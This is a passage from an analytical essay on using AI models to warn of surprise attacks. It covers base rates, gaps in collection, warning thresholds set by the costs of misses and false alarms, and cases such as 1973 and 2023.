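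The agency can correct this by adjusting the odds. An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the real ratio of attacks to routine exercises is 2 to 98. Multiplying them gives odds of 8 to 98, or a chance of about 7.5 per cent.

Balancing also cannot add variety. To match 980 routine exercises, the agency would have to show the model each of its 20 attacks 49 times, and the model might memorise them. If the labels are the analysts' verdicts, both methods will put 16 of the 20 attacks in the "routine" group.

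### Wider sources and gaps in collection

Adding outside sources can help correct slanted files, but a few may not be enough. In the study of Ukrainian prediction markets, Ukrainian military sources removed only a small part of the error that English-language material had added. Balakrishnan and colleagues want the American and British governments to go further by adopting shared standards for recording conflict data and using a set of models trained on different kinds of data, whose answers analysts would compare. Agreement between these models would be stronger evidence than agreement between several general chatbots, but not much stronger if all the data came from places the agencies already watched.

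With less effort, an agency could show where nobody was looking by attaching to each region's file the number of satellite passes, informants and intercepted channels for that month. Analysts of Iraq's chemical weapons could then have noticed that satellites were photographing the sites more often.

In the border example, the lack of an advance report is more reassuring in Region A, which the agency watches closely, than in Region B, which it hardly watches. If the agency stopped watching a region altogether, the lack of a report there would not change the best estimate from the base rate of 2 per cent. A model can learn this only if the files distinguish "we looked and saw nothing" from "we did not look".

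An advisor can also withhold judgement when it has too little information. One instruction that Schoenegger and colleagues tested let the models decline questions they could not forecast, and the models declined about 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers compared each forecast with an ordinary forecast for the same question, so their results do not show whether the models declined the hardest questions.

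Slanted files can make a model confidently wrong, so its confidence is a poor guide in a blind spot. It would be safer for the model to withhold an answer whenever the records show that nobody was watching.

Withholding judgement is worthwhile mainly if someone then gathers more evidence. Suppose a reconnaissance flight costs $100,000 and detects four attacks out of five. Flying over all 493 unreported exercises in Region B would cost about $49 million and find six or seven of the eight hidden attacks. If being caught unprepared costs $100 million each time, as assumed earlier, the flights would save far more than they cost.

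### How many false alarms is a warning worth?

Once an advisor has produced a probability, somebody must decide whether it is high enough for a warning. If the chance of an attack is p, staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Warning is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or 0.99 per cent. The table applies this threshold to the 1,000 exercises.

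| Situation | Exercises | Attacks | Chance of attack | Warn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance report, either region | 35 | 10 | 29% | Yes |
| No report, Region A | 472 | 2 | 0.42% | No |
| No report, Region B | 493 | 8 | 1.62% | Yes |

In Region B, the agency would raise 493 alarms for eight attacks, with no reports to support them. At $1 million per call-up, the alarms would cost $493 million and could prevent $800 million of damage, a saving of $307 million. But that saving would disappear if each of the 485 false alarms also cost about $630,000 in lost trust. A loss that large is quite possible, since a single alarm in the spring of 1973 badly damaged the credibility of Israel's chief of staff.

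The agency also can't be sure that Region B is above the threshold. With only eight attacks in 493 exercises, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.2 per cent. This uncertainty matters less when cheaper responses are available. The agency could send a flight when the chance of an attack is 1.6 per cent, and recommend calling up reserves when it is 29 per cent.

An agency should test its model on past misses, false alarms, and periods when nothing happened. If the test contained only misses, such as those of October 1973 and October 2023, a model that always warned would get a perfect score.

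Egypt's build-ups in late 1971, late 1972, spring 1973 and October 1973 would make a better set of test cases, because the agency would want a warning about the October 1973 build-up and perhaps the spring 1973 one, but not the earlier two. Iraq in 2002 would expose a model that infers threats too readily. Current models' training data includes the outcomes of these cases, so the agency would need models trained only on text from before the events, or secret cases that never appeared in the training data.

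### Would a model that has read every post-mortem do better?

A current model has probably processed most of the public inquiries into intelligence failures, which few analysts have time to read. It might therefore recognise an old mistake in a new setting. In 2023, for example, it could have pointed out that the theory about Hamas resembled the theory about Egypt. In the test on the 2026 war with Iran, several models gave good reasons not to expect a repeat of the previous war, which offers some support for this hope.

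Governments hold inquiries into disasters but rarely into years when nothing went wrong, so a model that learned mainly from inquiries could be too quick to predict a surprise attack like the one in October 1973. Knowing the lesson also doesn't guarantee using it. Israeli analysts knew the story of 1973 well, yet Israeli intelligence failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 2023. Similarly, the agents in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* usually had the decisive evidence when they gave a wrong diagnosis.

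Betts's argument that a cure for one error encourages another applies most clearly to the warning threshold. Without a report, a model that couldn't tell the two border regions apart would put the chance of an attack at 1.04 per cent in both. That is just above the threshold, so the model would warn about all 1,000 exercises. If the agency raised the threshold slightly to stop these false warnings, the model would warn only after a report and miss ten attacks.

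New information makes the choice less severe. If the files recorded how closely the agency watched each region, the model would raise 528 alarms and miss two attacks. At the earlier prices, this would cost $728 million, compared with $1,000 million for warning every time and $1,035 million for warning only after a report. Betts's argument is therefore much stronger against making an advisor more or less suspicious than against improving collection and records. The improvement might not last, because the neighbour could discover where the agency had started looking and prepare its attacks elsewhere.

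Models could also make overcorrection worse. American analysts became more suspicious of Iraq after 1991, but an ally's analysts could have drawn a different lesson from the same events. If a developer retrained a widely used model after a missed attack, every agency that relied on it could become more suspicious on the same day.

Post-mortems are probably most useful for suggesting explanations that analysts have overlooked. They are a poor basis for estimating how likely those explanations are, because that also requires records of cases where the same signs led to nothing.
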